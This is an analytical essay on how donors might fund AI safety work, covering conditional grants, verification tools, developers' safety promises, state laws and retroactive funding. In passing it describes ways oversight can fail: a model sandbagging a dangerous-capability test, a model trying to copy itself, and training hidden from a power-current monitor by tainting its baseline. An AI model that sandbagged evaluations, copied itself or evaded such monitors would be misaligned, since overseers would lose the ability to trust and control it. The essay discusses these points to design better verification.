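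The people doing the work in aid also had much less at stake. In all four cases staff could draw their basic pay whatever the verifier decided, and in Zambia the bonuses averaged about 10% of a health worker's salary. None of this evidence covers a donor who holds back two-thirds of a small nonprofit's budget. A bonus on the Zambian scale would be safer for the sandbagging team, but too small to deter a team that cared only about money. If salaries came to $600,000, a 10% bonus would be $60,000. Cutting corners would save the team $400,000 and lose it, on average, $36,000 of that bonus.

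Even small payments may influence people by showing them what the donor considers important. De Walque and colleagues think this explains much of the effect of performance pay in Argentina and Nigeria. If so, a donor might get some of the same benefit from a discretionary grant by telling the team which results matter most.

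## Safety commitments by AI developers as the condition for money

A donor could make a payment depend on how an AI developer behaves, instead of on research that a small team produces. One of the essays answering Manifund's 2026 prize question proposed automating this. Donors' money would sit in escrow, and a developer would receive it only while machines confirmed that it was keeping its safety promises. If the machines detected a breach, payments would stop within milliseconds. Readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, didn't like the essay. It ended up with a score of −2 and a single comment. But any plan to pay developers for good conduct would need most of the same premises:

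1. Donors have more money than people they trust to spend it well.
2. Recipients will exaggerate their safety work to get the money.
3. Engineers can turn a developer's promises into facts that a machine can check.
4. Nobody, including the developer, can tamper with the checks.
5. The developer cares enough about the money to change what it does.

The shortage of grantmakers makes the claim about trust plausible. The claim about exaggeration is weaker for small teams, since Hazell met few grifters as a grantmaker. For large companies, OpenAI's record on one famous promise gives it some support. The amount of money involved and the state of the technology are bigger problems for the plan.

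### Whether a large developer would notice the money

The essay's only commenter objected that AI safety philanthropy rarely goes to large developers, so donors usually have no funding to withhold from them.

The sums support the commenter. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in roughly $1 billion a week, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in grants this year.

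This falls far short of what the earlier condition for honest work requires. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing and promises a fifth of it, $4 billion, to safety research. If it breaks the promise, it can spend the $4 billion on products. With a check that passes an honest developer 90% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time, donors would have to hold back about $6.7 billion a year. A perfect check would reduce that to $4 billion, but donors would then be paying for the whole safety programme.

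If Anthropic's co-founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion pledge each year, the $5.6 billion would equal only about six weeks of OpenAI's revenue. The source of the money would also be awkward. An offer to OpenAI would look like one competitor paying another to slow down, and an offer to Anthropic would return the money to the company it came from.

Donors could afford cheaper promises, such as giving outside testers two weeks with a new model. But a company of OpenAI's size has little reason to let donors inspect it for a few million dollars. The commenter thought compute verification (checking what AI chips are used for) was extremely promising, but mostly as a tool for governments. A donor can withhold its money but can't fine a company or close a data centre, as a government can.

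### Proving how a model scored

The essay's first tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove a model's score on a safety test while keeping the model secret. The developer first publishes a kind of digital fingerprint that commits it to one exact version of the model. The auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer returns the score with a proof that the committed model produced it. Since the developer can't change the model after seeing the questions, it can't train the model to answer them.

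Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, estimate that such a proof takes 131 seconds to produce for a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The auditor can check it in under half a second. The researchers timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so they did not time a complete audit. The test text was only a few hundred words long.

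Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

An auditor also needs to know that customers get the model that passed the test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular reply came from a committed model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI. FlashProve works on a 400-billion-parameter open model from Meta, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). But each proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as computing the reply normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable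 inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Spot checks would make this affordable. If an auditor asked for proof of one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after the developer had sent it, the developer's computing bill would rise by 7–10%.

These proofs guarantee that the computation was done correctly, but not that the test measured the right thing. If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer can still prove that the model got a reassuringly low score.

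### Secure hardware

The second tool is secure hardware, or a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter through software. The chip also signs a statement of what software it loaded, which outsiders can check remotely. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted link to the AI chip adds less than 7% overhead when running a small language model and almost none for larger ones.

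Google has used this hardware in a pilot where outside testers couldn't see the model's parameters and Google couldn't see the test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute ran the tests with unreleased questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Hiding the questions helps a verifier because a developer that sees them can prepare for them. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had already released, so it doesn't show that a developer would open its most powerful model to such a test before launch.

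The technology is improving quickly. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the lack of support for several AI chips working together as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that also encrypts the links between chips.

Physical access is a harder problem. Chip makers designed this hardware mainly to protect customers from snooping by cloud companies, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that it isn't secure by design against someone with physical access to the machine. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access, and under the essay's plan it would have a financial reason to exploit it.

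The essay also proposes an automatic auditor inside the secure area to watch for breaches such as unauthorised connections or a model's attempts to copy itself. A program can detect unauthorised connections if it has a list of the authorised ones. Copying is harder to judge because engineers routinely copy models to back them up or serve more customers.

### Accounting for every chip

A developer could pass all these checks on one set of machines and train a dangerous model on another. The essay proposes giving every AI chip an identity number and comparing its power use with the developer's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar idea, which it calls compute accounting. An inspector estimates how much computing a developer's chips did in total and checks that declared work explains nearly all of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*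 (2025), part of the research the commenter recommended, shows how this could rule out forbidden training at a data centre. If the declared jobs use up the centre's whole capacity and none of them helped train a forbidden model, no capacity was left to train one there.

The computation a developer declares is hard to match with what an inspector measures. An AI chip can run at anything from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity, so counting chips and hours isn't enough. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer honestly declares one training run, but its chips did 50% more work than declared, so a third of the work the inspector measured would look unexplained.

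Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a simpler check. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip answered queries or sat idle, the two permitted activities. Software learned those patterns and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that alternated with ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

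The test used one chip and a very small model, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. The check also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. So an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

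An automatic gate would also have trouble with false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise over 1,100 an hour, and the money would almost never be available. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and a verifier could wait until several chips raised alarms together. Even so, Kimpson treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors do, because the operator may have an innocent explanation. There is also no benefit to stopping a grant in milliseconds when the next tranche is months away.

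Inspectors also lack a device that records all traffic in and out of a data centre, which could help them check what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for one, but leaves others to rerun the recorded work and search the building for secret communication devices.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records and visit data centres. Proof of training and counters built into chips still need research. The counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread enough. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that compute accounting was less than a year away, which now looks optimistic. *Recent work on AI workload verification*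 (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, found in December that verification tools were still not ready to deploy.

For now, donors can probably do more by funding this research than by waiting until they can make their money conditional on the methods it produces. Some donors apparently fund it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods, and its cover image includes the logo of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

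### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known dispute over a developer's safety promise involves OpenAI, and better technology would not have settled it. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

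*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got anything close to 20%. Executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company and was still honouring the commitment. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also refused computing power to the team it had called its main research bet on the problem, so it is hard to argue that it kept to the spirit of the commitment, even if it kept to the wording.

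One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and the amount depends heavily on the method. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year. Over four years it could use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years. Safety research would get 80 unit-years, or about 5% of the total, if the promise meant 20 units each year, but only 20 unit-years, or 1.3%, if it meant 5 units each year. OpenAI could also leave most of the promised computing until the last year, which ends in July 2027.

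A donor who wanted to pay for such a promise would have to specify the number of chip-hours per quarter, the type of chip and the projects that count. According to Kahn, OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter. An auditor could have compared that budget with records of what the chips ran, without any new cryptography.

Deciding which projects count as safety work would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer, but it also makes the model easier to sell. A company could reach 20% by relabelling work it was going to do anyway. The donor and the company could agree on a list of projects in advance and let an outside specialist rule on additions, but the company would have to show the specialist its research plans.

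### Which promises an outsider can confirm

Here are four common promises, from the easiest to confirm to the hardest.

| Promise | What an outsider can confirm | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the document exists, and when it changes | Whether staff follow it |
| Let a named group test each model before release | When the group got access and what it tested | Whether the access was good enough, and whether the released model is the same one |
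| Spend a set share of computing on safety | Very little without internal records | What counts as safety |
| Stop if a model becomes too dangerous | Very little unless the developer reports the danger | The danger level, the tests and the decision to stop |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. A donor can check a company's website to see whether it has published a framework, but the company could break the second commitment for years without anyone outside finding out.

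Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments because a developer agrees to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In its early 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) worried that tests of models' abilities weren't mature enough to support these commitments. It also noted that outside testers already had trouble getting access to models, and it expected tighter security to make this worse. Secret testing of the kind Google piloted could remove one reason for refusing access. A donor could pay for access with a fixed start date and a minimum number of days, and the testers themselves could confirm both.

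A developer can also rewrite its own framework. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, and critics complained that it had dropped what many had understood as a commitment to pause development at certain levels of risk. Anthropic said that if it held back alone, less responsible companies would get ahead. A grant that required Anthropic to "follow its safety policy" would have become easier to satisfy as soon as the policy changed. The condition should name a dated version of the document and specify what happens to the money if the developer changes it.

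### What state laws could supply

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose some of this information. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

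Donors can use the frameworks as a starting point for writing conditions, but paying a company to publish one makes no sense when the law already requires it. A donor would have to ask for something extra, such as a promise not to weaken the framework for two years. The incident reports would be useful to a verifier, but the grant agreement should require the company to hand over copies so that the donor doesn't depend on what the states release. A lack of reports proves little, because a company might not notice an incident or might not consider it serious. Whistleblower protection helps because employees are most likely to know that a report is missing.

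The Illinois audits could be the most useful, because they would give donors an independent check at no extra cost. A donor could release a tranche if the auditor found no serious breach of the framework. The value of such an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, where factories did both, auditors passed most of the plants that broke the limit. Donors should find out how the first Illinois audits work before tying money to them.

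The laws also show how little a financial threat means to the largest companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. The legal duty, the publicity and the risk of a larger penalty later probably matter more than the fine.

### Where a condition could change behaviour

Small developers are more promising because New York's $500 million threshold exempts most start-ups, so a donor or investor could ask them to do voluntarily what the law requires of large companies. Checking is also easier, since a start-up that rents all its chips from one cloud company can share its bills, which would show roughly how much computing it used. It could still rent more elsewhere, so the agreement should require it to declare every supplier.

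Investors already release money in tranches, and could add a safety condition. Suppose a start-up raises $20 million, with $5 million paid at signing and $15 million after a named group has tested its model. The test costs the start-up $500,000 in delays and staff time. If it has a 90% chance of passing when it cooperates properly and a 60% chance when it only pretends to, pretending reduces its expected funding by $4.5 million. Even a poor check therefore seems more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

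But the start-up may be able to raise the same $15 million elsewhere. If the terms were 5% worse, failing the check would cost it only $750,000. The expected cost of pretending would then be $225,000, which is less than the $500,000 it would save. A condition is therefore weaker when the recipient can easily replace the money. It works best when several investors insist on the same terms, or when a donor offers a better deal than the start-up could get elsewhere.

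Paying in tranches also gives a funder leverage only until the last payment. A board seat or a charter rule can last longer, which is why ARIA wanted its £18 million to go to a nonprofit with a board committed to its mission. Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat. The grant was worth $30 million, which OpenAI now earns in a little over five hours. Control through a board can also weaken. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the staff rebelled and Altman returned.

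Nonprofits that test developers' models depend heavily on grants, so they would certainly take a condition seriously, but it could make them responsible for something they can't control. Suppose a group has to test new models from three developers before release, and each developer independently has a 70% chance of allowing it. The group would meet the milestone only about 34% of the time, however good its work was. It would be fairer to pay the group for testing every model it could access and for publishing which developers refused. A developer might also find that publicity harder to ignore than a nonprofit's loss of a grant.

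### When donors own shares in the companies being checked

The groups that check AI companies may soon get much of their money from people who own shares in those companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and employees. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash charity expense, and says nonprofits are about to receive enormous sums. Older funders have a similar conflict of interest if Chen is right about where they keep their wealth.

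If a nonprofit discovered a serious flaw in Claude and the news took 1% off Anthropic's share price, the co-founders' pledge would lose about $1.1 billion, more than philanthropists have given to AI safety in most years. The donors might welcome the report anyway, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But the nonprofit would know that its findings could make its donors poorer, and it might word its report more gently without being asked.

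The choice of grantees could have a larger effect than any pressure on individual reports. Donors who work at Anthropic will probably see the value of tests that help a company release models safely, but they may be less enthusiastic about a campaign to stop it from building them. Groups that work on such tests would then grow faster than campaign groups, even if every donor acted in good faith. Gates's complaint that grassroots campaigners get very little money fits this pattern, but that was true before the Anthropic money arrived, so the new donors can't be the main cause.

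An essay on the EA Forum in early 2026 suggested ways to test the worry over five years, such as checking whether money from Anthropic shares grows to more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI developers grow more slowly than the rest. Its author acknowledged having no figures for the present share, and raised the best objection, that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another and some may fund its critics. Governments and foundations with no stake in AI could also dilute the new donors' influence.

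A badly designed conditional grant would make the conflict worse. A donor who dislikes a report can refuse to renew an ordinary discretionary grant, but with a conditional grant the donor could also hold back money for work the group has already done. The wording of a milestone could also favour the company, for example by requiring the developer to confirm the findings before publication.

A well-designed escrow grant could protect a group that tests AI models better than a discretionary grant paid in instalments. The donor would put the money in escrow at the start and agree to release it when the group had tested the model by a stated method and published the results, whatever they were. Someone with no shares in the company that developed the model would choose a reviewer, who would check only whether the group had followed the method. The donor couldn't then withdraw the money because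 of an embarrassing result. It could still refuse the next grant, so a group that tests Anthropic's models also needs funders who don't own shares in Anthropic.

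## Discretionary grants, retrospective reports and retrospective payment compared

A donor who doesn't want to write milestones can still take results into account, either by reviewing what a team achieved before deciding on its next grant or by paying for work after it is finished. AI safety funders mostly pay in advance and let results influence the next grant. A few have tried paying for finished work, with very small sums.

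### How AI safety funders pay now

Foresight Institute usually pays each AI safety grant in one lump sum, according to its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025). For large multi-year projects, it may pay in tranches, each of which depends on the team completing and reporting its previous milestones. The team must also have used its money wisely, and the guidelines don't provide for an outside verifier, so Foresight keeps plenty of discretion. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, so few teams are likely to be paid in tranches. All grantees must report twice a year on progress against agreed milestones.

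The AI Safety Fund asks for milestones but doesn't appear to tie payments to them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund of over $10 million with several philanthropists, and the developers' industry body now runs it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The developers are donors, and outside researchers receive the money. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI agents, required every proposal to include a timeline with "well-defined milestones", which helped evaluators judge whether the project was feasible. The call also limited projects to one year and $500,000. The cap partly serves the purpose of a milestone check, because the fund can't lose more than $500,000 before the team has to apply again.

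Other funders attach almost no terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, also Dustin Moskovitz on which grants to make. Nearly every grant on its 2026 list is for "general support", which the recipient can spend as it thinks best. For example, the two donors gave the research group Simplex $647,000 between them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators advised Tallinn in the previous round. A lot of effort went into choosing grantees in that round, and the list mentions no payments that depend on results.

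According to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker can promise a group more money for meeting milestones, give it unrestricted money, pay for only part of its work, or offer to fund the team for a different project. After making a grant, the grantmaker might talk with the group every other week or once a year.

### What discretion does well

A grantmaker who doesn't have to negotiate milestones can act quickly. 80,000 Hours quotes Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving on a grant to two researchers who were leaving a large AI developer to start a new organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

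Discretion also lets a donor use knowledge that would be hard to put in a contract. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, explains that one of the four people who first funded Timaeus had already mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland. The grant was meant to test whether a new approach to interpretability was worth pursuing, so nobody expected a finished product. Hoogland says the money let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other funding, so the benefit was mostly an earlier start.

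The same review describes $37,000 in grants to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that had been running on $35,000 a year. ChinaTalk later covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it, which nobody would have set as a milestone. Richardson works for Manifund, which made these grants, and the review invites readers to fund more of them, so it is not a neutral sample. It does include a few disappointments, such as a report for policymakers that was never written.

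Many grants are also too small for outside verification. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, its regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, an average of about $15,400 each. A $50,000 review of the kind considered earlier would cost more than three times the average grant.

The prospect of renewal can also keep a team honest, without the cash shortfall that a conditional grant creates. Suppose the sandbagging team gets $1 million at the start of the year, and the donor will pay another $1 million for a second year if it likes the results. As before, honest work costs $600,000 a year and superficial work $200,000, and the donor approves of them 90% and 30% of the time. A team that cared only about money would cut corners in the second year, when it has no further grant to lose, and keep $800,000. But it would want to reach that second year. Working honestly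 first, it can expect

$400,000 + 0.9 × $800,000 = $1,120,000,

compared with $800,000 + 0.3 × $800,000 = $1,040,000 if it cuts corners in both years. So the donor gets honest work in the first year even from a cynical team, and an honest team has all the money it needs from the start.

The incentive is fragile, though. If there is more than about a 17% chance that the donor won't renew for some unrelated reason, such as a change of strategy or a fall in Anthropic's share price, the cynical team does better by cutting corners from the start. The prospect of renewal also has no effect in the last year of a relationship, and it works only if the team knows its renewal is in doubt. 80,000 Hours has heard several stories of grantmakers who thought they had warned a grantee about poor performance, only for the grantee to be shocked when the money stopped.

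### Long grants and short grants in the life sciences

The best evidence for giving researchers time and freedom comes from US biology and medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large research charity, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the NIH.

HHMI appoints scientists for five years and lets them choose what to work on. The first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who isn't renewed gets about two more years of funding to wind down. A standard NIH grant pays for a particular project, usually over a shorter period, and the money stops if the NIH doesn't renew it. HHMI's terms roughly match what Manso's theory recommends for encouraging exploration, which is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

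The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first, then compared how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that HHMI funding increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Their topics changed more too, so they were probably taking bigger risks and not just benefiting from HHMI's prestige.

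HHMI looked for scientists who were about to do outstanding work, and weighting by past achievements can't fully correct for that selection. Its scientists could also hold NIH grants, so some of the effect may come from larger budgets. HHMI combined long terms, freedom and a gradual phase-out of funding, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

The study also covers only scientists with excellent track records, so its results support giving five years of general support to an established AI safety researcher more than to an unknown team. It did not test milestone payments that an outside reviewer approves. It does suggest that a donor can lose a lot by making researchers justify a fixed project every few years, which many conditional grants would require.

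### The complaint that funders have no written criteria

Discretion is less attractive to rejected applicants. In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group published a long critique of AI safety grantmaking on the EA Forum. Several major funders had rejected the group, and it was closing for lack of money, so the author had a personal stake in the argument.

The critique examined five institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants. The author found nobody on their AI safety teams who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. In their rejection letters, the funders praised parts of the group's work but gave no scores and named no standard it had failed to reach. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants but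 didn't refer to them directly in its letter. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said.

The author used to help US counties distribute money for homelessness services. Independent judges scored every application against a public rubric. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. The author wanted AI safety funders to write similar rubrics but remain free to overrule the total score if they explained why.

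Grantmakers gave several replies:

- One worried that groups would chase the numbers, for example by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. The author answered that a rubric can score the quality of meetings too.
- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately uses people with different principles, so it has no single set of criteria. Each evaluator there scores an application from −5 to +5, and at the time a grant needed an average of about 2.9.
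- Another grantmaker had once hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar, but had come to think such estimates were too difficult to get right.
- In the comments, a grantmaker said that very few qualified people want to do the job full time, so hiring takes a lot of effort for a few hours of work a week.

The critique is convincing about how funders treat applicants. A group that doesn't know what a funder wants can't plan, and might hire staff for a programme the funder was never going to support. The critique is less convincing about the quality of funders' decisions, because it offers no evidence that funders with rubrics choose better projects. Its description also doesn't fit every funder. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call listed eight criteria, though it didn't say how much each one counted.

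A rubric for choosing grantees is different from a condition for paying them, but both require the funder to write down its standards. A funder that can't explain what would make an advocacy group successful will also have trouble writing a milestone for it.

### What a report can do after the money is spent

Most discretionary grants require grantees to report, but funders and outsiders rarely check systematically what past grants achieved. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, was surprised that nobody had yet done this for the fund's grants. He searched online for the results of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them, and judged each against its original purpose, or against something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

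| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. The share would rise to 74% if all six grants with little information also succeeded. Those six received more than a third of the money. When Sempere followed up some of the missing results, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of visible results is weak evidence that a grant failed.

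Readers disagreed about whether the results were good. One thought there were so many successes that the fund must have been too cautious. Another pointed out that about as many grants did better than expected as did worse, which suggests that the fund had judged its grantees well. Seventeen assessed grants are too few to be confident in either conclusion, especially if one great success could be worth more than all the others combined.

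The review showed donors that grantees who had already done similar work tended to do better, which is useful for choosing the next round of grants. Even a clear success can be hard to interpret, however. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but nobody knows how many of those viewers became researchers or donors.

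Reports can also affect a team's reputation, but only if people see them. Sempere kept most of his assessments private because he thought a mistaken one could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. These decisions were considerate, but they limited what other donors could learn.

When grantees do their own reporting, some never send a report. Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* notes that many recipients of his grants programme had not replied, in some cases because his request went to their spam folders. They already had the money, so they lost little by not replying.

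A donor also cannot correct for results that a team leaves out of its report. If an interpretability team tests twenty possible explanations of a model's behaviour, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking right by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A report that describes only that explanation can be accurate and still mislead the donor. A discretionary grant could require the same list of planned experiments as a conditional one, without making any payment depend on it.

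### Paying for finished work

With retroactive funding, the donor doesn't need to predict who will succeed and doesn't pay for failures, but somebody has to pay the researchers in the meantime.

One solution is the impact certificate, a share in whatever a donor may later pay for a project. In an example from Manifund, a team wants $5,000 to build a model for predicting pandemics. An investor called Ivan offers $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which would give him half of the shares. Other investors make their own offers. If the offers add up to the team's minimum by a set date, the project goes ahead; otherwise it gets nothing. If a donor later valued the finished project at $10,000, Ivan would receive $5,000, but if the project flopped, he would lose his $3,000.

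Manifund began as an attempt to create impact markets, according to *What Happened to Impact Markets*, a retrospective by one of its founders. The idea for these markets came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Scott Alexander wanted to try it partly because he disliked choosing winners himself.

Alexander promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors backed 18 projects. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that over the next six months, some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything they had put in, while others became worth far more than investors had predicted. Five judges then valued every project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation.

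So the mechanism worked, in the sense that investors paid first and some lost money on bad projects. It did not save much labour. Five judges each valued 18 projects, making 90 judgements in total, or one for every $222 Alexander had promised. Larger projects would need fewer judgements per dollar, but each judgement would take longer.

In his next round Alexander mostly went back to choosing projects directly. He and his judges gave $1.35 million to 33 projects, according to *Manifund Q1 Retro*, and offered the remaining applicants a place in an impact market. *Retro Funder Profile and Manifund Team Recs* lists five possible buyers for that market, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together the five gave away roughly $5–33 million a year for all purposes, so investors had to guess how much of it would go to certificates for finished projects. Escrow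 would help here too, because investors could see the money before they backed anyone.

Impact markets can also fund projects that do more harm than good, because an investor can lose only what it puts in. Suppose a project costs $1 million and is equally likely to do $3 million worth of good or $5 million worth of damage. On average it does $1 million worth of damage, before counting its cost. But if donors pay $3 million for the good result and nothing for the bad one, an investor expects to receive $1.5 million and will back it. This could easily happen in AI safety, since research that makes AI systems safer sometimes also makes them more capable. Donors could refuse to buy certificates in projects that looked dangerous at the start, but then somebody would again have to judge projects in advance.

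### Prizes and promises to buy

The sponsor of a prize fixes the payment in advance, unlike a retroactive funder. The Manifund contest entry that called for large prizes suggests one of at least $100 million for AI safety, modelled on the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. That prize was $10 million, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. The entry treats this as excellent value for the sponsor. But the teams spent an average of about $3.8 million each, and average winnings were $385,000, so they must have had other reasons to enter, such as fame, future business or a wealthy backer's interest in rockets.

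Small AI safety teams have few such backers. If 26 teams of five entered a similar contest, 130 people, or more than 9% of the field by Abramovitch's rough estimate, would all be working on one target. The main argument for a prize is that it might attract people from outside the field whom no grantmaker has heard of. It might also attract Google, which could pay for its entry out of revenue, so the organizers would need to specify in the rules whether large AI developers can win.

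The essay says only that the target for its $100 million prize should be hard to reach and easy to judge. Choosing that target is the most difficult part. Judges can easily tell whether a spacecraft has reached space twice in two weeks, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether an AI system is safe. A vague target may produce no winner, and so can a clear one if it is too hard. The Google Lunar X Prize expired without a winner, although some of its teams later landed on the moon under other contracts.

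Smaller bounties avoid much of this. The essay suggests $50,000 to $500,000 for results such as reproducing the main claim of a paper. However, AI agents can now rerun many published analyses cheaply, so a bounty that looked fair when announced could later pay $50,000 for an afternoon of computing. A sponsor should set short deadlines and review its prices often. It should also expect many AI-written entries, which somebody has to judge.

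An advance market commitment is a promise to help pay for a product once it exists and customers want it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. Manufacturers that met the standard received a subsidy on top of the low price that poorer countries paid, but only for doses that countries ordered. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one.

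The essay proposes using the same method for interpretability tools and outside audits, with donors adding to what AI developers pay. With ordinary milestones, donors can end up paying for a test that no developer ever runs, and this method addresses that weakness. But when it was used for vaccines, an earlier vaccine of the same kind was already on sale in rich countries. Large drug companies could also finance production for years, whereas a small AI safety nonprofit would need an investor. Developers might also buy a subsidised tool because it is cheap or looks good, so donors should require evidence that the developers' staff use it.

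The 2026 essay that proposed increasing large grants at checkpoints recommends combining several methods. Small, fast grants would go to untested people, specialists would distribute modest budgets in their own areas, and prizes would pay for clearly defined results. A larger project would get money to expand, then more if there were concrete signs that it could use the additional money well, such as research output, technical progress or successful recruitment.

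These growth grants would suit an organisation that has done well with ten people and wants to employ fifty. But the proposal does not say who would judge the signs or whether a good result would oblige the donor to pay. Without those terms, the grants would be ordinary discretionary renewals. Recruitment is also a risky condition, because a group that must hire forty people to get its next grant has an incentive to hire unsuitable candidates.

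### One team under four arrangements

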